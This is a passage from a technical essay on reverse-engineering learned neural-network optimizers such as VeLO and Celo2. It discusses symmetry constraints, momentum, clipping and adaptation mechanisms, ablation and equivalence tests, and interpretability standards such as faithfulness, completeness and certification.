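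Sobotka and colleagues then added a penalty for breaking these constraints to the meta-training objective. Optimizers trained with a stronger penalty reduced the loss more slowly, including on most of the network designs not used in meta-training. The researchers take this as a sign that being free to break the constraints is important to learned optimizers.

Ordinary clipping can also produce updates that don't sum to zero when the gradients do. Suppose the weights from one input to three classes have gradients of (3, −1, −2), which sum to zero. Clipped at 1.5, they become (1.5, −1, −1.5), which sum to −1. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs, (1, −1, −1), which also sum to −1. With three or more classes, the only continuous update function whose steps sum to zero whenever the gradients do is a straight line through zero. A strict translation penalty would therefore rule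 out clipping and learning-rate adaptation and leave something close to gradient descent with momentum and a schedule, so it is unsurprising that such an optimizer is slower.

Breaking the constraint from translation symmetry cannot itself help. Subtracting the average from the clipped gradients gives about (1.83, −0.67, −1.17), which again sum to zero. The corrected step gives exactly the same loss and later gradients as the uncorrected one, so an optimizer that receives only gradients would continue as before. The slowdown under the translation penalty must therefore come from something else that the penalty changed. The same argument applies to another of their experiments, which blended Lion's steps with those of momentum. A larger share of Lion gave more translation breaking and a lower loss, but the breaking did not cause the improvement (leaving aside weight decay, which uses the parameters'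 values).

Step size is probably part of the explanation. The measure is absolute, so doubling every step doubles the departure, and the learned optimizers took their largest steps at the start. An optimizer can also reduce the penalty just by taking shorter steps, which would slow training. Dividing each departure by the length of its step would separate the two effects.

Moving along the other two symmetries could help more, because it changes later gradients. For example, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 gives the same output if the weights are changed to 6 and 1, since only their product matters. But if the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to that product, the gradient changes from (3, 2) to (1, 6), and a small step of gradient descent reduces the loss almost three times as much. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that learned optimizers may be moving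 to such better starting points, a tactic known as teleportation.

Zamir, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries*, added teleportation to a learned optimizer and tested it on two families of two-parameter functions, one of ellipses and one resembling Rosenbrock. The learned optimizer without teleportation consistently did better. They have a theoretical reason to expect a benefit, because for convex functions the part of a Newton step (which uses the full curvature of the loss) at right angles to the gradient leads, at least initially, towards points where the gradient is no smaller. Their negative result is only weak evidence against Sobotka and colleagues' suggestion, because learning when to jump is hard in itself and the functions had rotational symmetries that neural networks do not share.

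With batch normalization, breaking the symmetry can also act as a learning-rate schedule. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights halves their gradient, so a step of gradient descent is half as long. Because the weight vector is also twice as long, the step rotates it only about a quarter as far. Steps that lengthen the weights therefore lower the effective learning rate for later steps.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that the noise in the learned steps had fewer extreme values than the noise in the gradients. Any update function that flattens at large gradients has this effect, which they describe as noise clipping.

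### A loss that rises after step 500

Sobotka and colleagues saw the loss start to rise after about step 500 on two of the three kinds of network, those with sigmoid activations and those with batch normalization. It did not rise on the third, the Leaky ReLU network. The meta-training runs had lasted at most 200 steps.

*Learning Gradient Descent* described a similar failure in 2017. Listing an optimizer's mechanisms does not predict this failure. One possible cause is the LSTM's memory, which can change by up to 1 in either direction at every step and keep growing, whereas a GRU's state is bounded. After 500 steps, the memory may hold values that never occurred in a run of 200. Resetting the optimizer's state at step 400 while keeping the network's weights would test this. If the rise came later or disappeared, the memory would be the likely cause. If it came at the same time, the cause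 would more likely be how the rule handles a nearly trained network.

The rise in loss coincided with more extreme values in the learned steps. The gradients changed in the same way, so the rising loss could have caused the extreme values.

### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) scaled learned optimizers up much further in *VeLO*. They used about 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train a single general-purpose optimizer, also called VeLO, on tasks ranging from image classifiers to small Transformers. They trained it to minimize the training loss at the end of each run.

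VeLO has two levels. An LSTM with 512 units looks after each array of parameters, such as one weight matrix. It receives summary statistics of the array's gradients, the recent trend of the loss, and the fraction of the run completed. The LSTM does not compute the steps itself. It writes the weights of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units, by mixing sets of weights that meta-training has stored. The tiny network then computes an output d for each parameter in the array, and the parameter moves by

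Δp = 0.001·d·exp(0.001·c)·‖p‖

Here c is a step-size signal from the LSTM, and ‖p‖ is the length of the vector of all parameters in the array.

Metz and colleagues found that VeLO's step sizes for different arrays in the same model differed by up to six orders of magnitude on three small models, far more than under the hand-designed optimizers they examined. The last factor in the formula, the array's length ‖p‖, could account for much of this. If a weight matrix has a length of 10 and a bias vector 0.01, their steps differ a thousandfold even when d and c are the same. LARS and LAMB, two hand-designed optimizers, also scale each layer's steps using the length of its weights. Dividing VeLO's recorded steps by ‖p‖ would show how much variation the learned part adds.

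The steps also followed a schedule. In two runs that the authors examined more closely, step sizes rose quickly, fell quickly, rose slowly for much of the run and fell again near the end. The first rise and the last fall resemble ordinary warm-up and decay. The authors had not seen the slow rise before, but it too may come partly from ‖p‖, because a network's weights often grow during training. If ‖p‖ grew by 0.1% per step, the step size would become 2.7 times as large over 1,000 steps. In larger experiments, the parameters grew enough to cause numerical problems, which the authors fixed with a small penalty on large weights.

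VeLO's schedule needs no hidden clock because the user enters the planned number of steps, which strongly affects training. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four large benchmark problems, entering a number of steps that matched either the full time limit or 75% of it. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the smaller number on an advertising dataset, and only with the larger number on a molecular dataset. Rezk and colleagues conclude that, contrary to the original claim, VeLO has a setting that needs tuning. VeLO had the lowest final training loss on one of the four problems, although they had not tuned the hand-designed optimizers.

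VeLO's reaction to the loss is more surprising. Metz and colleagues trained an image classifier but gave VeLO the validation loss instead of the training loss. When the network began to overfit and the validation loss stopped improving, VeLO took smaller steps, which reduced the overfitting. Meta-training had not used validation data. But a rising training loss often means the steps are too large, so meta-training would favour cutting the step size whenever the loss rises, whichever data the loss is computed on. Engineers follow the same rule when they lower the learning rate after progress stalls.

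Averaging the gradient over a larger batch of examples makes it less noisy, so training can use fewer steps, but only up to a point called the critical batch size. Metz and colleagues trained two small Transformers on about 524,000 examples at many batch sizes. The largest batch, of 65,536 examples, allowed only eight steps. VeLO's critical batch size was about ten times that of the best hand-designed optimizer.

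Earlier research had found that momentum and better scaling of the steps both raise the critical batch size, and VeLO has both. Only the learning rates of the baselines (Adam, momentum and gradient descent) were tuned for each batch size, whereas VeLO could also adapt its schedule to the number of steps. A baseline with a tuned schedule would be a fairer comparison, particularly in a run of eight steps. VeLO's advantage disappeared on Transformers with about 100 million parameters, which suggests that it depends on how similar the task is to the meta-training tasks.

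### Why the 2021 method does not transfer directly

Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering VeLO, in the manner of the 2021 study, as an open question. In a brief analysis of their own, they recorded the LSTM outputs that set the tiny network's weights on about 100 tasks and plotted a sample in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar outputs close together. Outputs from similar tasks formed groups, as did outputs from similar times in training, so the outputs depend on both. The plots do not show what the resulting update rules do.

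Several features of VeLO get in the way of a fuller analysis.

A single 256-by-256 Jacobian could describe every parameter's copy of a 2021 network, but VeLO's LSTMs have to be analyzed together because at each step they share the largest values that any of them produces. An LSTM with 512 units has 1,024 state variables, so a model with 50 arrays, and so 50 LSTMs, has 51,200, not counting the running averages for each parameter. The Jacobian of this combined state has about 2.6 billion entries. Numerical methods can find its leading eigenvalues without storing it, but it also changes abruptly whenever a different LSTM supplies one of the largest values.

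The eigenvalues would also be less informative. VeLO receives three running averages of the gradient, and its designers set their momentum values to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. These three numbers would appear among the eigenvalues however meta-training went, so a slow mode is not evidence of learning in VeLO, although it was in the GRUs. A researcher would have to look instead at how much weight the tiny network gives each average, which changes whenever the LSTM rewrites the network.

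The update function is also no longer a single curve, because a parameter's step depends on its gradient, running averages and current value, and on the rest of the array. VeLO divides each input by its typical size across the array, so shrinking all the gradients and averages a thousandfold leaves the tiny network's inputs almost unchanged. As a result, neither the effective learning rate nor a fixed point at zero gradient has a useful meaning.

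The input that tracks progress through the run is a smaller obstacle. It changes at every step, so VeLO has no true fixed points until training ends, but in a run of 10,000 steps each change is only 0.01% of the input's range. A researcher could hold this input at 10%, 50% and 90% of the run and search for fixed points at each value, much as Hannagan froze the inputs of the Continuous Thought Machine. The searches would also have to hold the loss and the normalized gradients constant, and their results would apply to real runs only if the LSTMs adjust faster than those inputs change.

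Experiments on whole runs avoid these difficulties. Metz and colleagues split 620 training runs in two and compared ways of continuing after the first part. Giving VeLO a fresh state often caused a large spike in the loss. Keeping its state and raising the planned number of steps to the new total worked best in 49% of cases. A fresh state returns VeLO to the start of its schedule, where the step size rises quickly, which could explain the spike. To test this, one could give VeLO a fresh state but set its training progress to a later point.

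### Smaller rules in newer optimizers

Some newer designs leave less for meta-training to learn, which should make them easier to analyze. The network in *Celo2* has two hidden layers of eight units and a few hundred weights. It has no recurrent state, and its memory consists of running averages with fixed settings. Three track the gradient, with the same settings as in VeLO, one tracks the squared gradient, with a setting of 0.95, and some compressed averages cover whole rows and columns. The user sets the step size, schedule and weight decay, so meta-training determines only how to combine the gradient, the averages and the parameter's value into a direction.

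A researcher could examine that function exactly, because the network uses ReLU units, each of which is either off or passes its input through unchanged. For any given pattern of active units, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and 16 units allow at most 65,536 patterns. The researcher could record which patterns occur in real training and read off the weights on each running average, without the approximation error of linearizing a GRU. This analysis would describe only the network's raw output. *Celo2* then orthogonalizes the output for each weight matrix, which makes the step act about equally strongly in all directions but also makes each parameter's update depend on the outputs for other parameters in the matrix.

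*Celo2* mostly tests its design by removing or changing components and measuring the loss, but one comparison also gives evidence about what the network learned. The paper trained GPT-2 with Muon, which orthogonalizes ordinary momentum, and with a version of *Celo2* that differed only in orthogonalizing the learned network's output instead. The learned rule was ahead for most of the run, but the final validation losses were almost equal, at 3.3559 for *Celo2* and 3.3564 for Muon. The two rules might still take different steps, and comparing their directions on the same gradients would show whether the network had learned something close to momentum.

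Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, make the use of past gradients visible in the design itself. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate periods. The first holds the newest gradient, the second averages up to two older ones, the third up to four, and so on. For each group of up to 256 parameters, a network with 37,389 weights predicts a coefficient α for every average S:

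Δx = −(α₁·S₁ + α₂·S₂ + α₃·S₃ + …)

The coefficients play the role of the weights K(i) in the linear account of momentum, except that they can change at every step and differ between groups. They cannot be negative, and their sum is always below 2. The optimizer can vary the learning rate and the length of its memory, but it cannot clip individual entries or give two parameters in a group different rates.

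Choi and colleagues tested how much the coefficients matter. When they replaced the learned coefficients with equal ones of the same total after 5 or 15 steps of training a small image classifier, the average training loss from then until step 200 rose by about 17%. On a vision Transformer with the total fixed at 1, all three runs with equal coefficients diverged, while all three with learned coefficients finished. The learned coefficients also changed during training, so the network had not settled on one fixed form of momentum.

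However, equal coefficients are only one possible fixed rule. With six full averages, they give past gradients a mean age of about 14 steps, which corresponds to momentum with β ≈ 0.93, a value nobody tuned for the task. A stricter test would replace the changing coefficients with the best constant ones. Results on nine tasks with graph-structured data suggest that the difference could be small there. The learned optimizer averaged 76.4% accuracy and tuned momentum averaged 76.2%, with a spread of about 0.3 points between repeated runs.

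This optimizer also bears on the argument about symmetries, because it shows that a learned optimizer can do reasonably well without breaking the translation constraint on output biases. In a classifier with up to 256 classes, all the output biases share the same coefficients, so their steps sum to zero whenever their gradients do. The optimizer cannot break this constraint, yet it reached 31.2% accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-100, compared with 25.4% for Adam at its default settings and 33.5% for tuned AdamW.

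*GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025) moves further from the familiar rules by introducing a network that receives the gradient of each training example instead of the average over a batch. Gradients of 1 and 1 have the same average as gradients of 10 and −8, but the second pair point in opposite directions. Gelberg and colleagues prove that no network could approximate some established algorithms, including ones that estimate curvature, from the average alone. Learned optimizers built on their design needed up to 4.63 times fewer steps than Adam. Such an optimizer could learn to use curvature, which none of the four mechanisms from 2021 describes. Varying the spread of the gradients while holding their average constant would test whether the optimizer's steps depend on more than the average.

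## Whether naming the mechanisms explains the update rule

The analysis of the 2021 networks produced a list of four mechanisms: momentum, gradient clipping, learning-rate schedules and learning-rate adaptation. To treat that list as a complete explanation of the update rule, one has to accept four premises:

- The named mechanisms are really present in the trained networks.
- Together they reproduce the networks' updates.
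- They account for the networks' lead over momentum, RMSProp and Adam.
- They hold in optimizer states and on tasks that nobody has inspected.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues write that they "still lack a holistic picture of how these are stitched together", which leaves open whether the mechanisms reproduce the optimizer's updates. But they also introduce the mechanisms as "responsible for" the learned optimizers' "superior performance", and none of their experiments tests that claim.

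### Known shapes and known names

The evidence that the mechanisms are present is the best of the four, but it may be partly labelling. The researchers interpreted each update function by comparing it with the curves of hand-designed rules, and this method can only identify mechanisms that are already known.

A little algebra makes the charge sharper. For small gradients, any smooth update function is approximately

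Δx ≈ a(h) + b(h)·g

where a(h) is the step at zero gradient and b(h) is the slope. When the state h changes, this line can only shift, because a changes, or tilt, because b changes. A researcher with the four template curves would call the shift momentum and the tilt adaptation or a schedule, and would call any flattening at large gradients clipping. Almost every rule with a memory would therefore earn at least one of the names. Suppose, for example, that an optimizer remembered only the largest gradient of the run so far and kept drifting against it. Its curve would shift up and down as momentum's does, although its memory never fades and ignores most gradients.

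Fixed-point analysis would detect this lookalike, because the Jacobian would have an eigenvalue of 1 and small gradients would not affect the state. The method therefore does not depend on shapes alone, but it still needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and they recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

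For learned optimizers, the dead salmon is an untrained GRU, which could already earn three of the four names: momentum, clipping and adaptation.

Comparing trained and untrained networks supports only the findings where meta-training changed a measured quantity, such as the clipping range, the length of the schedule or the top eigenvalue. The evidence for momentum, clipping and schedules is therefore good on the tasks where the study found them. The evidence for adaptation is a little weaker, because the study reports no sweep of gradients on untrained networks.

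A good reply to the labelling charge is that the researchers found the S-shaped curve of fixed points and the backward-bending update function on MNIST, though neither matched any of the templates. The method can evidently expose unfamiliar behaviour even where it cannot explain it. But it could miss behaviour that depends on how the gradient changes over several steps, because an update function gives the response to a single gradient and the fixed-point search holds the gradient constant. For example, neither might show that a network reacts in some special way when the gradient changes sign three times in a row.

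### Parts without a wiring diagram

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) recalls the biologist Lazebnik's question of whether a biologist can fix a radio. An engineer traces the components and draws a circuit diagram, and then knows enough to reproduce what the radio does. The biologist in the story takes a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each and records the noises they make.

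By the engineer's standard, the 2021 study explains only one optimizer, the GRU trained on linear regression, which a single mode could replace. That GRU only matched the performance of tuned momentum. The study reports no similar replacement for any of the four optimizers that beat the baselines.

Reconstruction is harder than collecting the parts, because the same parts can go together in different ways. Take momentum with β = 0.9 and clipping at ±1. There are at least three ways to combine them:

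| What the rule clips | Velocity v' | Step | Total movement after one gradient of 100, then zeros | Long-run step under a constant gradient of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient | 0.9v + clip(g) | −αv' | 10α | 10α |
| The step | 0.9v + g | −α·clip(v') | 54α | α |
| The velocity | clip(0.9v + g) | −αv' | 10α | α |

All three rules combine momentum with clipping and have the same settings. Yet after a single unusually large gradient, the rule that clips the step moves the parameter more than five times as far as the other two do, because its unclipped velocity takes 44 steps to fall below the threshold. Under a steady gradient, the rule that clips the gradient takes steps ten times as long as the others.

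The one-unit optimizer with the tanh is a smooth version of the rule that clips the velocity. The published evidence only weakly suggests which rule the trained networks use. If the rule clips the gradient, the curve flattens at the same gradient thresholds in every state, whereas under the other two rules the thresholds shift with the velocity. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the thresholds consistent across states, which fits clipping the gradient best, but they don't report how much the thresholds varied. Adding a schedule and adaptation allows many more arrangements of the mechanisms.

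### When two optimizers are the same

A reconstruction also needs a standard for success. Lessard and Udell (2025), in *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms*, propose one that does not depend on how an algorithm stores its memory. Two algorithms are equivalent if, from suitable starting states, they evaluate gradients at the same sequence of points whenever they receive the same sequence of gradients.

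For linear algorithms with constant settings, this has an exact test. Each algorithm has a transfer function H(z), an expression that encodes how a gradient affects every later point, with powers of z keeping track of the delay. Two algorithms are equivalent if their transfer functions are equal. For momentum and Nesterov momentum these are

momentum: H(z) = −αz / ((z − 1)(z − β))

Nesterov: H(z) = −α((1 + β)z − β) / ((z − 1)(z − β))

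The denominators agree because the two rules share the eigenvalues 1 and β. The numerators differ, so the rules are not equivalent. For a linearized learned optimizer, the transfer function is

H(z) = [K(0) + K(1)/z + K(2)/z² + …] / (z − 1)

where K(i) is again the weight on a gradient i steps old. Two such optimizers are therefore equivalent exactly when they give the same weights to past gradients, however different their eigenmodes look.

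One of the paper's examples shows that an algorithm's internal dynamics can differ greatly from its behaviour. The algorithm has two state variables and an eigenvalue of 2, so one of its modes can double at every step, and someone who plotted only the eigenvalues would expect it to diverge. But that mode never affects the point where the gradient is evaluated, so the transfer function simplifies to that of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2.

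Lessard and Udell also give cases where methods with different names follow the same rule. They list four published momentum schemes that generalize ordinary and Nesterov momentum, including the Triple Momentum Method and Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum, and show that with suitable settings all four cover the same family. They also compare NIDS and Exact Diffusion, two methods for optimization across a network of computers. NIDS was designed using differences between successive gradients, while Exact Diffusion came from a scheme of adapting, correcting and combining. Their transfer functions are identical, so they are the same algorithm despite being described in terms of different parts.

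The exact test requires linear updates and excludes settings that change with the step number, so it can check a learned optimizer's momentum near a fixed point but not its clipping, schedules or adaptation. To test the whole rule, one can feed the same recorded gradients to the network and to its reconstruction and compare their steps, which follows the idea behind the definition.

### How much of the lead do the parts explain?

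Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe no experiment that removes a mechanism from a trained optimizer and measures the effect on the loss. They are more careful in the appendix than in the main text, saying only that adaptation "presumably partially explains" the improved performance.

A reconstruction would put a number on it. Here is an example in which all the losses are invented. Tuned momentum has an average loss of 1.00 on some task and the learned optimizer 0.70, so the gap to explain is 0.30. A researcher builds a rule from the four named parts, taking every constant from the network's own curves, and this rule reaches 0.76. The share of the gap it recovers is

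(1.00 − 0.76) / (1.00 − 0.70) = 80%

The remaining 20% would come from unnamed mechanisms or from a poor fit of the named ones. The reconstruction of the optimizer that matched momentum is accurate, but that optimizer had no lead over momentum to recover, so the same fraction is roughly zero divided by zero.

The constants have to come from the network, because retuning them could close the gap by producing a different rule, as may have happened when Zheng and colleagues retuned the distilled equation on ResNet-50. To guard against this, a second number measures how much of the variation in the network's steps the reconstruction reproduces on the same gradients. A rule that recovers 80% of the gap but reproduces only 30% of the variation optimizes well but explains the network poorly. A rule that reproduces 95% of the variation but recovers only 20% of the gap would be more interesting, because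 most of the network's advantage would then lie in the small part of the variation that the named mechanisms don't explain.

Removing mechanisms one at a time gives different information. Most of this is possible without touching the network's weights. At each step, split the network's output into the step it would take for a zero gradient and the rest, which is its response to the current gradient. Then edit the output:

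| Mechanism to remove | Edit |
|---|---|
| Momentum | Keep only the response, scaled up so that steps in flat directions stay about as long |
| Clipping | Replace the response with the current slope times the gradient |
| Adaptation | Multiply the response by the slope at the same step of a zero-gradient run, and divide it by the current slope |
| Schedule | Start the state at a fixed point for zero gradient |

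The results need careful interpretation because one mechanism can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing either clipping or adaptation raises the loss from 0.70 to 0.73, and removing both raises it to 0.90. Each alone seems to account for a tenth of the lead, but together they account for two thirds. This is quite plausible for clipping and adaptation, since both limit the damage from large gradients.

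Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran into a related problem when they applied methods from neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand completely. They removed transistors one by one from a simulation of the chip while it ran three video games, and some removals stopped only one game. Each of those transistors performs some elementary operation that the game happens to need, so it would be wrong to conclude that its function is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. Likewise, if removing clipping ruins only the Rosenbrock runs, we learn that those runs need clipping, but little about how the network produces it.

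The VeLO paper comes closest to comparing familiar mechanisms with a learned optimizer. Metz and colleagues ran the hand-designed rule NAdamW on 83 tasks, using 1,000 trials per task to tune its learning rate, momentum, adaptive scaling, weight decay and a cosine schedule with optional warm-up. VeLO usually did better without any tuning. Familiar mechanisms with one well-chosen group of settings per task therefore do not account for VeLO's lead. VeLO may still use the same mechanisms, since it can change their settings during a run and between arrays of weights. The result does not carry over to the 2021 networks, which are far simpler and were compared with much weaker baselines.

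### Three names for two parts

The one-unit optimizer, h' = tanh(0.9h + g) with a step of −0.1h', showed momentum, clipping and adaptation, but a researcher can remove only two parts of it.

Setting the weight 0.9 to zero leaves a step of −0.1·tanh(g). This step still clips large gradients, but it has no momentum, and it no longer adapts because its slope at zero is always 0.1. Replacing the tanh with a straight line leaves ordinary momentum, without clipping or adaptation. Adaptation is useful, but it has no separate component in this optimizer. It occurs when momentum carries the state into the flat part of the tanh.

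The output edits described above could still switch off only the adaptation. They measure what an effect contributes to the loss, while changes to the weights show which effects share a cause. The edits are enough for an engineer who wants to borrow the useful effects, but explaining how the network works also requires changing the weights.

It is unclear which of the four named mechanisms are separate parts of the trained GRUs. The S-curve looks much like a larger version of the one-unit case. Checkpoints of a network from different stages of meta-training could help show whether adaptation is a separate part. If adaptation always appears as soon as the network has both a slow mode and a range of gradients that saturates it (the clipping range), and its strength follows from those two, it is probably a by-product. If two networks have the same slow mode and clipping range but adapt very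 differently, something else must be producing the adaptation.

### What other fields of interpretability ask for

Researchers have studied the same problem in larger networks under the heading of circuits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that studying a network's internal features one by one describes them in isolation, while a circuit also specifies how components affect one another. The 2021 list of mechanisms is closer to a catalogue of features than to a circuit.

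One of several tests a circuit has to pass is faithfulness. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use the term to cover both how well the circuit replicates the model's behaviour and how little the excluded components matter. The hypothetical reconstruction that recovers 80% of the gap does reasonably well on replication, but whatever it excludes accounts for the other 20%.

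Completeness is a stricter criterion, requiring the explanation and the network to change in similar ways when researchers damage both in the same way. Suppose that removing clipping raises the network's loss from 0.70 to 0.73 but the reconstruction's from 0.76 to 0.95. The network then has some other protection against large gradients that the reconstruction lacks, even if the reconstruction performed well before the damage.

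Even a perfect score would not make an explanation unique. In the same paper, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to check every subnetwork, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each subnetwork could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of about 45,500 interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly.

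Larger networks had more circuit readings, with the median rising from 38 at two neurons per layer to about 910,000 at five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. If something similar holds for optimizers, meta-training on varied tasks would leave fewer possible explanations, though nobody seems to have tried to count them.

One answer is that uniqueness does not matter as long as the explanation is useful. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. NIDS and Exact Diffusion are the equivalent for optimizers, and either description works as well as the other.

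But that comfort depends on the explanations agreeing on every input. The 85 subnetworks agreed on the XOR data, which consisted of zeros and ones with a little noise, but they may disagree on an input of 5. Similarly, an internal clock and a response to the gradients may both fit an optimizer's learning rate in one run but predict different rates in another, so the choice between explanations matters most for gradients that researchers haven't tried.

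### States and tasks that nobody inspected

There is little evidence on whether the mechanisms generalize. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed the best optimizer on each of four tasks, plus the one that matched momentum, and looked mainly at states that arose in runs on the training task. They suggest that their methods could later be used to tell when an optimizer trained in one setting will work in another. Their list of mechanisms also cannot include VeLO's responses to inputs that the 2021 networks did not have.

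A mechanism's name can even mislead on a new task, because people may expect the learned rule to behave like the hand-designed one. If the loss is divided by 100, RMSProp would take the same steps, but the linear-regression optimizer should slow down because its learning rate has an upper limit. Someone told that this optimizer has learning-rate adaptation, similar to RMSProp, might expect its steps to stay the same too.

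Here a researcher would predict the optimizer's behavior correctly from the curve of learning rates but wrongly from the name. This suggests a demanding test for the whole account. Before running the experiment, a researcher would write down what the mechanisms imply for the linear-regression optimizer when the loss is 100 times smaller or larger. On the smaller loss, most gradients should fall where the learning rate has reached its limit, so the optimizer should behave like momentum with a schedule and a learning rate that is far too low. On the larger loss, the steep directions should become unstable, but the bounded steps should keep the run from diverging, so the loss should stall. The researcher would also predict roughly how many steps the slow runs take and at what loss the others stall. The trained weights are public, so the experiment needs no new meta-training.

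If the prediction failed and the optimizer performed well on the smaller loss, the optimizer would have to contain some way of adjusting to scale that the published curves do not show.

### Understanding an optimizer and certifying one

How much the gaps matter depends on what the explanation is for. An incomplete explanation can still be very useful to a scientist. If the Rosenbrock optimizer lost half its lead when adaptation was removed, for example, engineers could try the same curve of learning rates in a hand-designed rule, and researchers could investigate what accounts for the other half.

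Anyone certifying that an optimizer is safe to use cannot ignore the unexplained remainder, because it may contain a rare failure. If one run in 10,000 diverges, a researcher who tests 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. A reconstruction that fits those 1,000 runs almost perfectly may still be wrong about the runs that diverge.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on this kind of problem for AI models in general. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure that training adds to a model and use it to estimate how often the model fails catastrophically, even if no test has ever produced a failure. A list of mechanisms would need enough detail to calculate that probability.

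Large AI companies have turned away from complete explanations as a near-term goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team can measure its progress directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to decompose networks into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. That team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Unlike certification, this work can be done with incomplete explanations.

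Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable as they stand, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence of hopeless tangles. Even if he is right, explaining an optimizer would also require working out how its neurons work together. That is far easier to attempt in a GRU optimizer, which has about 200,000 weights, than in a language model.

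A certifier may not need to know the mechanisms to guarantee some properties of an optimizer. For example, a GRU optimizer's readout weights and starting state are enough to calculate its maximum step size. If that maximum were 0.5, no parameter could move by more than 100 in 200 steps, whatever the gradients. This bound holds for every state and every task, but it does not ensure that the loss goes down. To guarantee that, the certifier would have to know how the optimizer's steps interact with the loss surface.
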